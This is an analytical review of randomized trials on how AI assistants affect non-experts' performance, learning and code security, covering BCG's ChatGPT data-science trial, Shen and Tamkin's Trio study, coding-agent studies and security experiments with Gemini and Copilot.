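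The number of perfect scores is surprisingly low even so. Suppose the data scientists had averaged full marks, so that the assisted consultants got 86% of the steps right, and suppose that mistakes on different steps were independent and the steps counted equally. The share getting all ten right would be:

0.86¹⁰ ≈ 22%

The actual figure was 3%. One explanation is that nearly everyone failed a particular step. The other is that the data scientists also lost many marks, in which case 86% of their average is well below 8.6 steps. The paper's main results don't include how many data scientists named the right customers, which would show how demanding the benchmark was.

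A breakdown by phase gives some support to the first explanation. If the published effects are added to the unassisted averages, the assisted group scores about 6 points below the data scientists on loading and initial cleaning, 8 below on merging and filtering, and 20 below on correcting missing and duplicate values. Mistakes in correction are easy to miss because code usually runs without an error even when the file contains a duplicate order.

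BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, claims that workers with AI can "sufficiently approximate expert performance" to do tasks previously beyond them. For this task, "sufficiently" would have to mean well enough for an expert to finish the work. BCG recommends that companies schedule reviews of such work and give generalists easy access to an expert. It also notes that most consultants already knew basic data cleaning from tools that don't require code, such as Alteryx, and so knew what a correct output should look like. Although they weren't experts in Python, they understood the purpose of the exercise, and someone without that background might have done worse with the same assistant.

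BCG also claims that the consultants and ChatGPT together did more than either could alone. Checking this requires an AI-alone baseline. On the final answer, the claim is true but rests on five people, since GPT-4 alone failed and so did every unassisted consultant. The claim cannot be checked on the step score because BCG does not report how many steps GPT-4 would have completed by itself. GPT-4 could have completed most of the steps despite getting the final answer wrong, so much of the 86% could be due to the model alone.

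The data scientists worked without AI, so the benchmark does not show what an employer would gain by giving the job to a data scientist with the same tool.

### Results by coding experience

Participants rated their own coding skill before the trial. The coding results below are percentages of the data scientists' average. BCG and the paper give the figures for people who had never coded and for competent coders, and the middle row follows from the paper's regression.

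| Coding experience | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coded | 29% | 84% | 55 |
| Basics only | 36% | 78% | 42 |
| Competent | 44% | 95% | 51 |

The gains are too similar to rank, given the margins of error. People who had never written Python gained about as much as competent coders but still finished about 11 points behind them. Without ChatGPT, many consultants did little more than open the files and clean the first few fields.

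On statistics, ChatGPT helped the least experienced most. It added 31 points for people who had never coded and about 16 for competent coders. The competent coders were already better at the task and ended up 5 points below the data scientists. On prediction, competent coders gained more than people who had never coded (27 points versus 9), though that difference could be chance. The 9-point gain has a standard error of almost 9 points, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT helped people who had never coded with prediction.

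BCG suggests that coding teaches an "engineering mindset", a habit of splitting a problem into checkable parts, and that this habit helps people use AI well. That is plausible, especially for the prediction task, where pasting in the whole question worked badly. But the study did not randomly assign coding experience, so people who learn to code may already have been more analytical.

### The half who did not finish

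Only 487 of the 986 consultants submitted work for both of their tasks, and the main analysis uses roughly these people.

| Stage | Assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 493 | 493 |
| Started the survey | 298 | 275 |
| Submitted the first task | 270 | 241 |
| Submitted both tasks | 260 | 227 |

Attrition can bias the comparison if ChatGPT affected who stayed in the trial. If the same sorts of people leave both groups, those who remain are still comparable, though they may be keener than the average consultant. But a consultant without ChatGPT who can't load the data after an hour might give up, while the same person with ChatGPT might submit something mediocre. The assisted average would then include weak performers whose counterparts had left the unassisted group, and the measured uplift would be too small. If ChatGPT instead kept strong but busy people in the trial by saving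 them time, the measured uplift would be too large.

Wiles and colleagues report that attrition did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.13 for finishing both tasks). That p-value matches a test of whether the 260 and 227 finishers could have come from an even split, which is less sensitive because it ignores that exactly 493 people began in each group. Comparing 260 out of 493 with 227 out of 493 gives a p-value of about 0.04. The paper's own figures for individual tasks show the same imbalance (p = 0.01 for submitting the coding task and 0.04 for prediction), so ChatGPT probably did affect who finished.

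The economist David Lee devised a method for limiting how much this can matter. It assumes that ChatGPT could keep people in the trial but could not drive anyone out. Everybody who finished without ChatGPT would then also have finished with it. The assisted finishers are therefore a mixture of people who would have finished anyway and extra people who finished only because they had ChatGPT. Nobody can tell which individuals are the extra ones, but the completion rates show how many there are:

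share to remove = (260/493 − 227/493) / (260/493) = 33/260 ≈ 12.7%

The analyst removes that share from the assisted group in two ways. Dropping the 33 highest scorers, as if all the extra people were the best performers, gives the lower bound on the effect, and dropping the 33 lowest gives the upper bound. Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would have finished whichever group they were in must lie between the two.

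The correction is smaller if the count starts from people who opened the survey. Of the 275 unassisted people who did, 227 (82.5%) finished. At that rate, about 246 of the 298 assisted starters would have finished, but 260 did, so the analyst removes 14. This is enough if people learned their group only after starting, because ChatGPT could not then have influenced who started. If they knew beforehand, the count should start from everyone assigned to each group, and the analyst should remove 33.

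The paper calculates the bounds separately for each task. The last column below is a harsher check, explained after the table.

| Task | Reported effect | Published Lee bounds | Worst case from assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 49.1 | 47.1 to 55.6 | 39 |
| Statistics | 20.0 | 19.4 to 20.1 | 15 |
| Prediction | 18.2 | 15.7 to 20.1 | 12 |

The published bounds are narrow. For statistics, 175 assisted and 154 unassisted people submitted work, so equalising the groups from assignment would mean removing about 12% of the assisted group. With a normal spread of scores, that would move the average by about 5 points in each direction. The published bounds are less than 1 point apart, so the researchers must have removed far fewer people. The paper does not explain how many they removed or which starting point they used, and the bounds may be too optimistic if people knew their group before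 they started.

The worst-case column removes the full surplus and supposes that every person removed had the highest possible score. For coding, the surplus is 167 − 133 = 34 people, provided that equal numbers in each group drew the task. If the data scientists averaged 80% of full marks, which is an assumption, full marks equal 1.25 on the relative scale. The assisted average would then fall to:

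(167 × 0.86 − 34 × 1.25) / 133 ≈ 0.76

The unassisted average is 0.37, which leaves an effect of 39 points. This calculation is harsher than a real Lee bound, since only five people had full marks. Attrition therefore can't explain the coding result and probably can't explain the other two.

Lee bounds apply only to people who would have finished whichever group they were assigned to. Another approach includes everyone and counts those who left as failures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that did this with 25 of its 153 participants, who had dropped out or missed too many sessions. Giving a coding score of zero to everyone at BCG who was assigned the task and submitted nothing would reduce the effect from 49 points to about 29. This intention-to-treat estimate includes even the 413 people who never started the survey, so it is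 a poor measure of how much ChatGPT helps someone who attempts the task.

### What they knew afterwards

After the tasks, both groups answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, on topics including filtering data in Python, the probability of three heads in a row, and machine learning. The groups' scores differed by 5 points or less on four of the questions. On the fifth, the assisted group scored 7.5 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the consultants' new capabilities disappeared once they no longer had ChatGPT.

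However, a five-question test can't detect much. The confidence interval for the Python question includes a gain or loss of nearly 8 points. The coin question had little room for improvement, since 91% of the unassisted group answered it correctly. BCG also notes that nobody had told the participants there would be a test.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT stopped people from learning. According to BCG, consultants who had done the coding task did no better in the test than those who hadn't, so 90 minutes of struggling with Python apparently taught little even to people without an assistant. A possible exception is one of the machine-learning questions, which people in the unassisted group were 14 points more likely to answer correctly if they had done the prediction task. The assisted group showed no such benefit, but with so many comparisons, this result could easily be luck. Shen and Tamkin's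 trial with programmers, in which the assisted group scored lower on a quiz, is better evidence of lost learning.

The result may also be different when people use AI to learn. The BCG consultants had to produce a deliverable by a deadline and had no reason to remember anything afterward. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students, mostly engineers, studied how large language models work. They were randomly assigned to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or anything except language models. They were to study for at least three hours a day for three days, and could bring a one-page sheet of notes to the exam. The ChatGPT group did better on average, but the gains were concentrated among students who rated themselves as good at prompting AI and checking its answers. The others gained little or even did worse.

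### More confidence in ChatGPT, in the wrong places

The researchers also tested whether using ChatGPT taught people what it could and couldn't do. After the tasks, participants estimated the probability that GPT-4 would correctly answer each of seven questions. GPT-4 usually answered three of them correctly, including a crossword clue. It almost always failed the other four, which included choosing the best move in noughts and crosses and splitting a bill between people who had ordered different things.

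The assisted group was 5 to 10 points more confident than the unassisted group on each of the four questions that GPT-4 failed. Averaging the published results gives a clearer picture of what went wrong:

| Average confidence in GPT-4 | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions it could answer | 74% | 77% |
| Four questions it could not answer | 70% | 77% |

The unassisted consultants could barely tell the two kinds of question apart, and the assisted consultants couldn't do so at all, even after up to three hours with ChatGPT.

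One likely reason is that participants saw ChatGPT's successes more clearly than its mistakes. It produced code that ran and explanations that sounded sensible, and nobody told participants which of their answers were wrong. The training may also have contributed, because it taught them how to get good results from ChatGPT.

The seven questions were puzzles and trivia, not data science, and they measured confidence in ChatGPT rather than in the consultants' own submissions. So the trial does not show that people handed in bad analyses they thought were good. Consultants who had overestimated GPT-4 before the trial still gained a lot from using it, though slightly less than the others. Overconfidence does more harm when somebody acts on the answer, and nobody did in this trial.

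### Newer tools, with no comparable trial

GPT-4 is a very old model, and the BCG tasks were deliberately set just beyond what it could do alone. A coding agent from 2026 might well complete the coding task without human help, as Opus 4.7 did with most of the robot programming. The most similar newer studies lack either non-experts or a group working without AI, so none provides an updated estimate of the uplift.

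*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which consultants, data analysts and managers used various AI models. Participants worked in their own fields, and more than 79% had at least three years' experience, so the results are about experts. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) followed graduate students on a data science course for product managers, who all had Google's Gemini assistant. Students with stronger technical backgrounds generally did better on open-ended work, but a time limit may have removed their advantage. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) examined how people with no training in data visualisation made and interpreted charts with ChatGPT, and catalogued how they failed.

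The most informative recent study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), used a task in which a polished result could be worthless. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring assessment. The 20 participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and they used GitHub Copilot as a coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

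The data did not record who had left, and the instructions warned participants about this. Participants had to construct a substitute, for example by treating a sharp fall in someone's meetings as a sign of departure. If the model then uses the number of meetings to predict departures, it only reproduces the rule that defined them, a mistake called label leakage. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task, it made this mistake and reported a meaningless accuracy of about 90% or more.

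Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with label leakage. Under a rubric like BCG's, which gives credit for each correct step, such a notebook could score highly for loading the data, training a model and reporting its accuracy. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Participants with more data science expertise tended to break the problem into parts and question the agent's assumptions, so they had finished less after half an hour. A study that counted only completed steps would have ranked them lower.

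## Developers learning an unfamiliar library

BCG's five-question test was too short to show whether people learn less when an assistant does the technical work. Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which 52 Python programmers used an unfamiliar library, is a better test. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but did clearly worse on the quiz afterwards.

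These results are good evidence that these participants learned less, but they don't show that AI slows people down. Even the lack of a clear speed gain may come from a detail of the instructions, because a pilot of the same experiment found a large gain. Many readers nonetheless took the results as proof that AI makes programmers slower and less competent.

### Two tasks, then a quiz

The library, Trio, is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database. Trio has some concepts of its own, such as the nursery, a block of code that starts several jobs at once and doesn't close until all of them have finished. Almost three-quarters of the participants had used asyncio, Python's better-known tool for the same purpose, so most were learning a new library for a kind of programming they had done before.

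The first task was to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run. The second was to fetch records from a store and handle any that were missing. The instructions explained the Trio concepts and gave examples. Both groups could search the web, and the assisted group also had a GPT-4o chat window with access to their code.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points in total. Participants found bugs, worked out what code did, or answered questions about concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because participants would have lost marks for syntax errors that a web search fixes in seconds. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers also told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150.

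### Four pilots

Before the main study, Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots, and each exposed a different problem.

In the first study, 39 people recruited through a crowdworking platform were given five tasks using the Trio library. Of those assigned to work without AI, 35% used it anyway. The logs showed people copying the instructions out of the editor and pasting finished code back in, and some participants admitted using AI.

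The second pilot used the same platform, with 107 people and stricter warnings. About 25% of the unassisted group still used AI for the coding and the quiz. The platform didn't offer screen recording, so the researchers had no good way to enforce the rule. This contamination makes the two groups more alike and tends to hide any effect. It is especially damaging in a quiz, where someone who pastes the questions into a chatbot gets a high score without having learned anything.

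For the third pilot, the researchers moved to another platform and recorded the screens of 20 participants. Nobody in the unassisted group used AI this time, but the recordings showed people scrolling back and forth through the quiz and using the code in one question to answer another. Test designers call this local item dependence, and it means the score partly measures test-taking skill. The researchers split the quiz into pages so that the questions on each page gave no hints about one another.

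They also cut the five tasks to two. An assisted participant who finished more tasks in the time allowed would encounter more Trio concepts and might score better for that reason alone.

The fourth pilot, again with 20 people, used a design close to the final one and found a large speed gain. Within the 35 minutes, 90% of the assisted group finished both tasks, compared with 60% of the unassisted group. The recordings suggested that the gap arose because several unassisted participants got stuck on ordinary Python, such as putting a value into a string or catching an error, even though everyone had said they wrote Python at least once a week.

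### What the syntax hints did to the speed gain

For the main study, the researchers gave everyone hints on string formatting and catching errors because they wanted to study people learning Trio rather than trying to remember Python.

| | Last pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 52 |
| Syntax hints | No | Yes |
| Finished, with AI | 90% | 100% |
| Finished, without AI | 60% | 85% |
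| Speed gain from AI (Cohen's d) | 1.11 (p = 0.03) | about 0.24 (p = 0.39) |
| Quiz loss from AI (Cohen's d) | 1.7 (p = 0.003) | 0.74 (p = 0.01) |

The 0.24 follows from the published p-value. In minutes, the main study's averages were about 23 with AI and 25 without.

Hints can shrink the speed gain from the same assistant, because they give the unassisted group some of the help that the assisted group could already get from the chat window. Suppose that the Trio part of the work takes 22 minutes with the assistant and 24 without, and that forgotten syntax adds another 6 minutes for the unassisted group. The assistant then saves 8 minutes if nobody gets hints, but only 2 if everybody does.

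Both versions are valid. The 8-minute figure is useful to an employer whose staff half remember Python, because they will forget syntax at work too. The 2-minute figure better measures how much the assistant helps with the new library itself. Much of what slows non-experts down is small and has little to do with the main subject. In Project Fetch, too, Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, before the more interesting robotics work began.

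But the hints may not fully explain the drop from 1.11 to 0.24. A pilot with 20 people gives a very rough estimate, and a difference this large between the two studies could arise by chance (p is about 0.12). The quiz effect also fell by more than half, even though the hints gave unassisted participants more time for Trio, which should have widened the quiz gap, if anything. Shen and Tamkin expected some shrinkage because pilots often exaggerate effects, so they planned the main study for a quiz effect half the size of the pilot's.

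The main study doesn't rule out a useful speed gain either. Its confidence interval runs from roughly 7 minutes faster with AI to 3 minutes slower. The average also conceals four censored times, all among the 26 unassisted participants. If the analysis counted each of the four as 35 minutes and they really needed 45, the true unassisted average would be higher by:

4 × 10 / 26 ≈ 1.5 minutes

The gap would then be about 3.5 minutes instead of 2. The completion rate was also 15 percentage points higher with the assistant, though Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11. These results show no significant speed gain, but they do not rule one out.

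### Fifteen points or seventeen?

The quiz result is clearer, but the published percentages are inconsistent. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27 and calls it 17%. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a difference of 17 percentage points, but its chart shows about 50% and 65%.

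The points settle most of this:

4.15 / 27 ≈ 15.4 percentage points

That matches the chart, so the unassisted average was probably about 65%. A fall from 65% to 50% is a relative drop of about 23%, so 17% isn't the relative loss either. It is safest to report the result in the original units, as 4.15 points out of 27. Rounding the percentages differently doesn't change d or the p-value, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

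The two groups differed somewhat at the start. Six people in the unassisted group got full marks on a five-question check of asynchronous concepts before the trial, compared with three in the assisted group, which may account for a little of the gap. But the assisted group was faster on a warm-up exercise that everyone did without AI, and the quiz effect barely changes when the analysis adjusts for warm-up time (d = 0.725).

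The largest gap was on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest, plausibly, that unassisted participants learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors. The median unassisted participant had three errors during the tasks, and the median assisted participant had one. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without errors, only two were in the unassisted group. Some errors teach people things about Trio that the quiz tested. For example, a programmer who forgets the keyword `await` gets a warning and has to work out why the function never ran.

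But the errors were not randomly assigned, and the breakdown by question type was not planned in advance. Assisted participants may also have read less carefully. One wrote, "I feel like I got lazy", and added that they hadn't read the introduction to Trio as closely as they otherwise would have. Several others wished they had paid more attention to the library or to the assistant's explanations.

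### Six ways of using the assistant

The averages cover very different behaviour. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 assisted participants into six patterns.

| What participants did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
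| Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people whose patterns are in the top half of the table scored about 33% on average. The 12 in the bottom half averaged about 69%, slightly above the unassisted group. The high scorers took about 23 minutes on average and the low scorers about 24. The four people who kept asking the AI to debug were slow enough to raise the low scorers' average above that of the high scorers.

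Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups in this table may have differed from the start despite the random assignment. That makes the table weak grounds for advice. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming can ask a good conceptual question and fix their own errors, and would probably do well on the quiz however they used the AI. The people who debugged with AI may have asked for help 5 to 15 times because they did not understand the library, and scored badly for the same reason. The paper's abstract comes close to giving advice when it describes three patterns that "preserve learning outcomes", but Anthropic states that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

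Sorting the patterns by score also creates some of the difference. If six groups of these sizes were formed at random and then split into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half, the halves would typically differ by about 15 points. The actual difference is 37 points, so how people used the assistant is probably related to how much they learned. The individual rows are much weaker evidence. For example, the highest score in the table comes from two people.

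A causal test would assign people to different ways of using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a test in which Bastani and colleagues gave high school mathematics students access to GPT-4. Students who could get solutions from it did better in practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, did not do detectably worse in the exam. This supports the idea that the harm to learning comes from handing over the work, though the participants were teenagers doing maths, not programmers working to a deadline.

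### Retyped code, an old model and an immediate quiz

Shen and Tamkin attribute the small speed gain to the time people spent on their questions, but the data only partly support this. One participant took six minutes to write a single query, in a group whose median time for both tasks was 19 minutes. People who asked more questions tended to take longer, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.35, p = 0.09) and may arise because people who are stuck have more to ask.

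Another reason is that many participants didn't want the assistant to do the work. Of the 25 whose recordings were available, nine never asked it to write any code. Participants most often asked for explanations, with 79 requests compared with 51 for code.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Goedecke points out that nine assisted participants copied the AI's code by typing it out by hand and another four mixed typing with pasting, together making up half the group. Goedecke calculates that the assisted participants were 25% faster if these people are left out, and argues that the trial is therefore weak evidence about people who paste the AI's code.

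Retyping is a poor use of time, and it didn't help people learn, because the retypers scored about the same as the people who pasted. But excluding the retypers undoes the randomisation, so the 25% figure is only a reasonable guess at how much time a quicker interface might save.

Goedecke also asks why a study funded by Anthropic used GPT-4o, an old model from a competitor. *Opinionated Read*, a critical blog post about the paper, suggests that this choice turns a finding about AI into one about a rival's product. The model's age matters less here than in most of these trials because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks, so a stronger model would have improved the code little. But it might have given clearer explanations or needed fewer follow-up questions, which could have changed both the times and the scores.

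*Opinionated Read* is more convincing when it argues that the trial would be hard to repeat. The paper does not name the coding platform, print the assistant's full instructions or publish the complete quiz. The trial required participants to have tried AI tools at least a few times but didn't measure their skill with them, which Shen and Tamkin accept as a limitation. The post also points out that the counts in the participant table didn't add up to 26 per group. The percentages beside them show that two counts had been swapped, and Shen and Tamkin corrected errors in that table four days after submitting the paper.

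Only four people in the trial had one to three years of coding experience, two in each group, so the post is wrong to claim that the least experienced participants became much faster with AI without learning less.

The most serious limitation is that participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks. Anthropic says the study doesn't resolve whether an immediate quiz predicts longer-term skill. The gap might close once people had used Trio for a week, or grow if the assisted group kept relying on the assistant. Results from other subjects are mixed. *Toward Measuring* describes a trial by Barcaui in which people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Across all the trials it reviews, however, the effects on later unassisted performance range from clearly negative to clearly positive.

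Participants also had little reason to learn the library, since they were paid the same whatever they scored and would probably never use Trio again. An engineer who has to maintain the code might ask the same assistant very different questions.

### Learning per task and learning per hour

Goedecke argues that someone who learns 75% as much from each task could still learn as much overall by doing more tasks. The trial could not test this because Shen and Tamkin had cut the number of tasks to two so that faster participants wouldn't encounter more concepts. That was sensible for measuring what people learn from a given piece of work, but it also removed one way an assistant might help them learn.

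If quiz scores measure learning, the unassisted group gained roughly 2.6 percentage points per minute (65% in 25 minutes) and the assisted group about 2.2 (50% in 23 minutes). To match the unassisted group's rate with the same average score, the assisted group would have had to finish in about 19 minutes. The four people who had the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes, but they averaged only 39%, or 2 points per minute.

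This calculation supports only limited conclusions because it assumes that everyone started with no knowledge and that each new task teaches as much as the last. It would also give a coding agent that finished both tasks in two minutes an excellent score for teaching, even if its user remembered almost nothing.

Goedecke also argues that companies pay engineers for working software, not for learning. If so, the lost understanding matters only when somebody needs it, for example because the code breaks. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured both the software people produced and how well they understood it. Their 35 participants, a mixture of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java program with a chat assistant running on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and another without an assistant. The researchers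 then planted four bugs in each program and asked participants to find them.

Participants needed about 14 and a half minutes to write a program with the assistant and nearly 25 minutes without it. Afterwards they found 80% of the bugs in the program they had written with AI, compared with 88.5% in the one they had written themselves, and they spent half a minute longer looking. For a single short program, the ten minutes saved outweigh the worse debugging. The disadvantage could be much greater in a large system, or months later, when even someone who wrote the code by hand has forgotten how it works.

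All of these participants already knew some Java, which may be why they saved so much more time than the Trio group. Anthropic likewise expects AI to save more time on familiar or repetitive work than on something new. But the two trials used different assistants, languages and tasks, so they can't show that familiarity is the reason.

### Coding agents

Shen and Tamkin's participants had to think of a question and move the answer into their own file. A coding agent removes both steps. Shen and Tamkin predict that agents would save more time and harm learning more, and Anthropic says the same of its own product, Claude Code.

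Nobody appears to have repeated the Trio experiment with an agent. The closest test is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half of the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave at most five lines of generic example code at a time. Both ran on GPT-4.1. Allowing a limited chatbot instead of banning AI gave students less reason to cheat, the problem that ruined Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots. The trial therefore compares two kinds of AI and has no group working without it.

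The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower when answering questions about their own code without looking at it (d above 0.8). These questions measure something different from the Trio quiz, because a person can know a language well and still not remember what a particular file contains. Some questions were about which functions were in the code, which gives an advantage to anyone who has typed the names. The agent group also did worse on questions about what a piece of code was for, but not on questions about how the page would change if someone altered a line, which are arguably the most useful ones to be able to answer.

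Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their page, such as a reset button, and everyone used the restricted chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the others, despite starting from better pages. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first pages were equally good, the agent group did worse. They conclude that the agent produced a better starting point but left people less able to extend the code.

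That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A student who built a good page with only the restricted chatbot is probably a stronger programmer than one who got an equally good page from an agent, and would be better at extending it even if agents did no harm. The analysis adjusts for scores on a 12-question test of web knowledge, but this can only partly correct for the difference in skill. The agent group, like the unassisted team in Project Fetch, had also just lost the tool they were used to. They had to switch to an unfamiliar one after five minutes of practice, while the other students kept the tool they had been using.

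Smaller studies of AI-assisted developers have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite two of them. In one, by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people performed better with GitHub Copilot but understood the existing code no better. In the other, by Alakmeh and colleagues, 21 people showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sorts ten experienced Copilot users into four types, so it has even fewer people per type than Shen and Tamkin had.

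The agent users in Balepur's trial also show how self-selection can produce the kind of pattern Shen and Tamkin found. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes without reviewing them. But the students who reviewed changes had also scored higher on the test of web knowledge before using the agent, averaging 71% compared with 60%.

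## Errors and security in unfamiliar code

The Trio participants who had used an assistant did worst on debugging questions. This matters more for the many mistakes that don't stop the program, because no error message alerts a beginner to them. For example, a program that connects to a bank should check the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. If the programmer switches the check off, the program still connects, but an attacker can pose as the bank and read everything the user sends.

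An assistant helps people get a program running. Someone who knows the domain then looks for problems that running it won't reveal, but a non-expert has no obvious reason to keep looking and may not recognise a problem when they see one.

This is how hidden errors can become more common even if the assistant's code is no worse than anyone else's:

insecure working programs = people × completion rate × share of working programs that are insecure

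Suppose 10 of 100 beginners can build a working login page unaided and 80 can with an assistant, and half of the working pages are insecure in both groups. Using the assistant then raises the number of insecure pages from 5 to 40. To keep it at 5, the assistant would have to cut the insecure share from 50% to about 6%. The harm depends on whether anyone puts the pages online, and on whether the people who needed the assistant would otherwise have given up or hired a professional.

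### Five flaws in a login system

In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 students and professionals, participants who used an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Codex is long obsolete, so the finding needs checking with later models.

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) studied 159 developers, mostly freelancers. Participants wrote part of a web application with user accounts, either without AI or with the free or paid version of Google's Gemini. The researchers asked all of them to pay attention to security.

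The study team first checked whether each submission worked, and 138 did. Two researchers then read the code independently, looking for five kinds of flaw, and resolved disagreements by discussion. As a cross-check, they ran two scanners, programs that search code for known dangerous patterns. A submission earned one point for each flaw it avoided.

| Working submissions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
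|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| User input can run as a database command | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| User input can run as code in a web page | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Site accepts requests forged by other sites | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

Jost and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.077) and no difference in completion time. But their published means and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for paid Gemini that runs from no gain to a gain of about 0.9 points. So a modest benefit is quite possible, and a large harm like the one Perry found is unlikely for this tool and task.

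Most of the apparent gain comes from password storage, where the two Gemini groups combined had the flaw less than half as often as the group without AI (p is about 0.01, uncorrected for the five comparisons). One explanation is that anyone building a registration form can see that it involves a password and ask how to store it. Forged requests are easier to overlook, and only four participants reported doing anything about them. Gemini's password code still needed checking, since one participant said its first version tried to save passwords as plain text.

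The score counts every flaw equally, although storing passwords as plain text is probably worse than accepting a badly formed web address. An average also doesn't reflect that an attacker may need only one flaw to break in. If a group's average improves from 1.8 to 2.3 out of 5, its applications are still too insecure to put online.

Participants still rated the security of their own solutions at 5.2 out of 7 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with the paid version. These ratings aren't directly comparable with a score out of 5, but people who fail most of the checks have little reason to feel so secure. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to know if it was insecure. BCG's consultants were similarly overconfident in GPT-4, though on puzzles rather than code.

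Asking people to think about security may also make the results look better than they would in ordinary work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers' security awareness, used tasks with no stated security requirements to see whether participants would think of security unprompted.

### Secure connections and a Gmail counter

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to unfamiliar code. They asked 44 professional developers with at least a year of Java experience to use two security interfaces, which are ready-made code for jobs such as encryption. They did not require a security background, and some of the developers had used the interfaces before.

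The simpler task used JSSE, Java's standard tool for encrypted connections, to connect a program safely to a server. In the harder one, participants had to add the login step to a desktop application that counts unread Gmail messages. They used Google OAuth, which lets a program read someone's Google data without knowing their password.

Each person did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. Everyone could search the web and knew the researchers would judge function and security. Mousavi and colleagues counterbalanced the study by randomly assigning participants to four groups of 11, one for each combination of task order and Copilot task. On each task, 22 people had Copilot and 22 did not.

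| | JSSE, with Copilot | JSSE, without | OAuth, with Copilot | OAuth, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 22 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Average minutes | 14 | 26 | 23 | 62 |
| Fully secure programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believed their solution was secure | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Said it was not secure | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Copilot helped people get the programs working, and its effect on finishing the OAuth task remained significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' background (p = 0.007). People with more programming experience, or who had used OAuth before, were also more likely to finish.

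But no program was fully secure. In the JSSE task, nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach. Every analysed OAuth program lacked the same three protections, including one that ensures the program completing a login is the one that started it. Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail counters from 10 to 20, but all of them were insecure, with or without Copilot.

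Scanners were little help in finding these flaws. One missed the JSSE mistakes in a preliminary test, and no automatic tool existed for OAuth mistakes. Two security researchers therefore checked every program against a fixed list. Their agreement, measured as kappa, was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance is important when nearly all the code is flawed. Two reviewers who each randomly marked 90% of programs as faulty would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but their kappa would be zero. A high kappa shows that the reviewers applied the list consistently, though both could still overlook a flaw that isn't on it.

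The results are weaker evidence that Copilot has no effect on security. A check that everyone fails in both conditions can't show whether Copilot makes failure more or less likely. The most informative flaw was using an outdated encryption standard or failing to specify one, which 18 people did with Copilot and 19 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 26 percentage points lower with Copilot to 17 points higher.

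The developers rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their prompts, but five had only copied a phrase from the task description. Another told Copilot to act as a security expert, and its first answer still contained all three JSSE flaws that the researchers found in the study. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot corrected one of the flaws.

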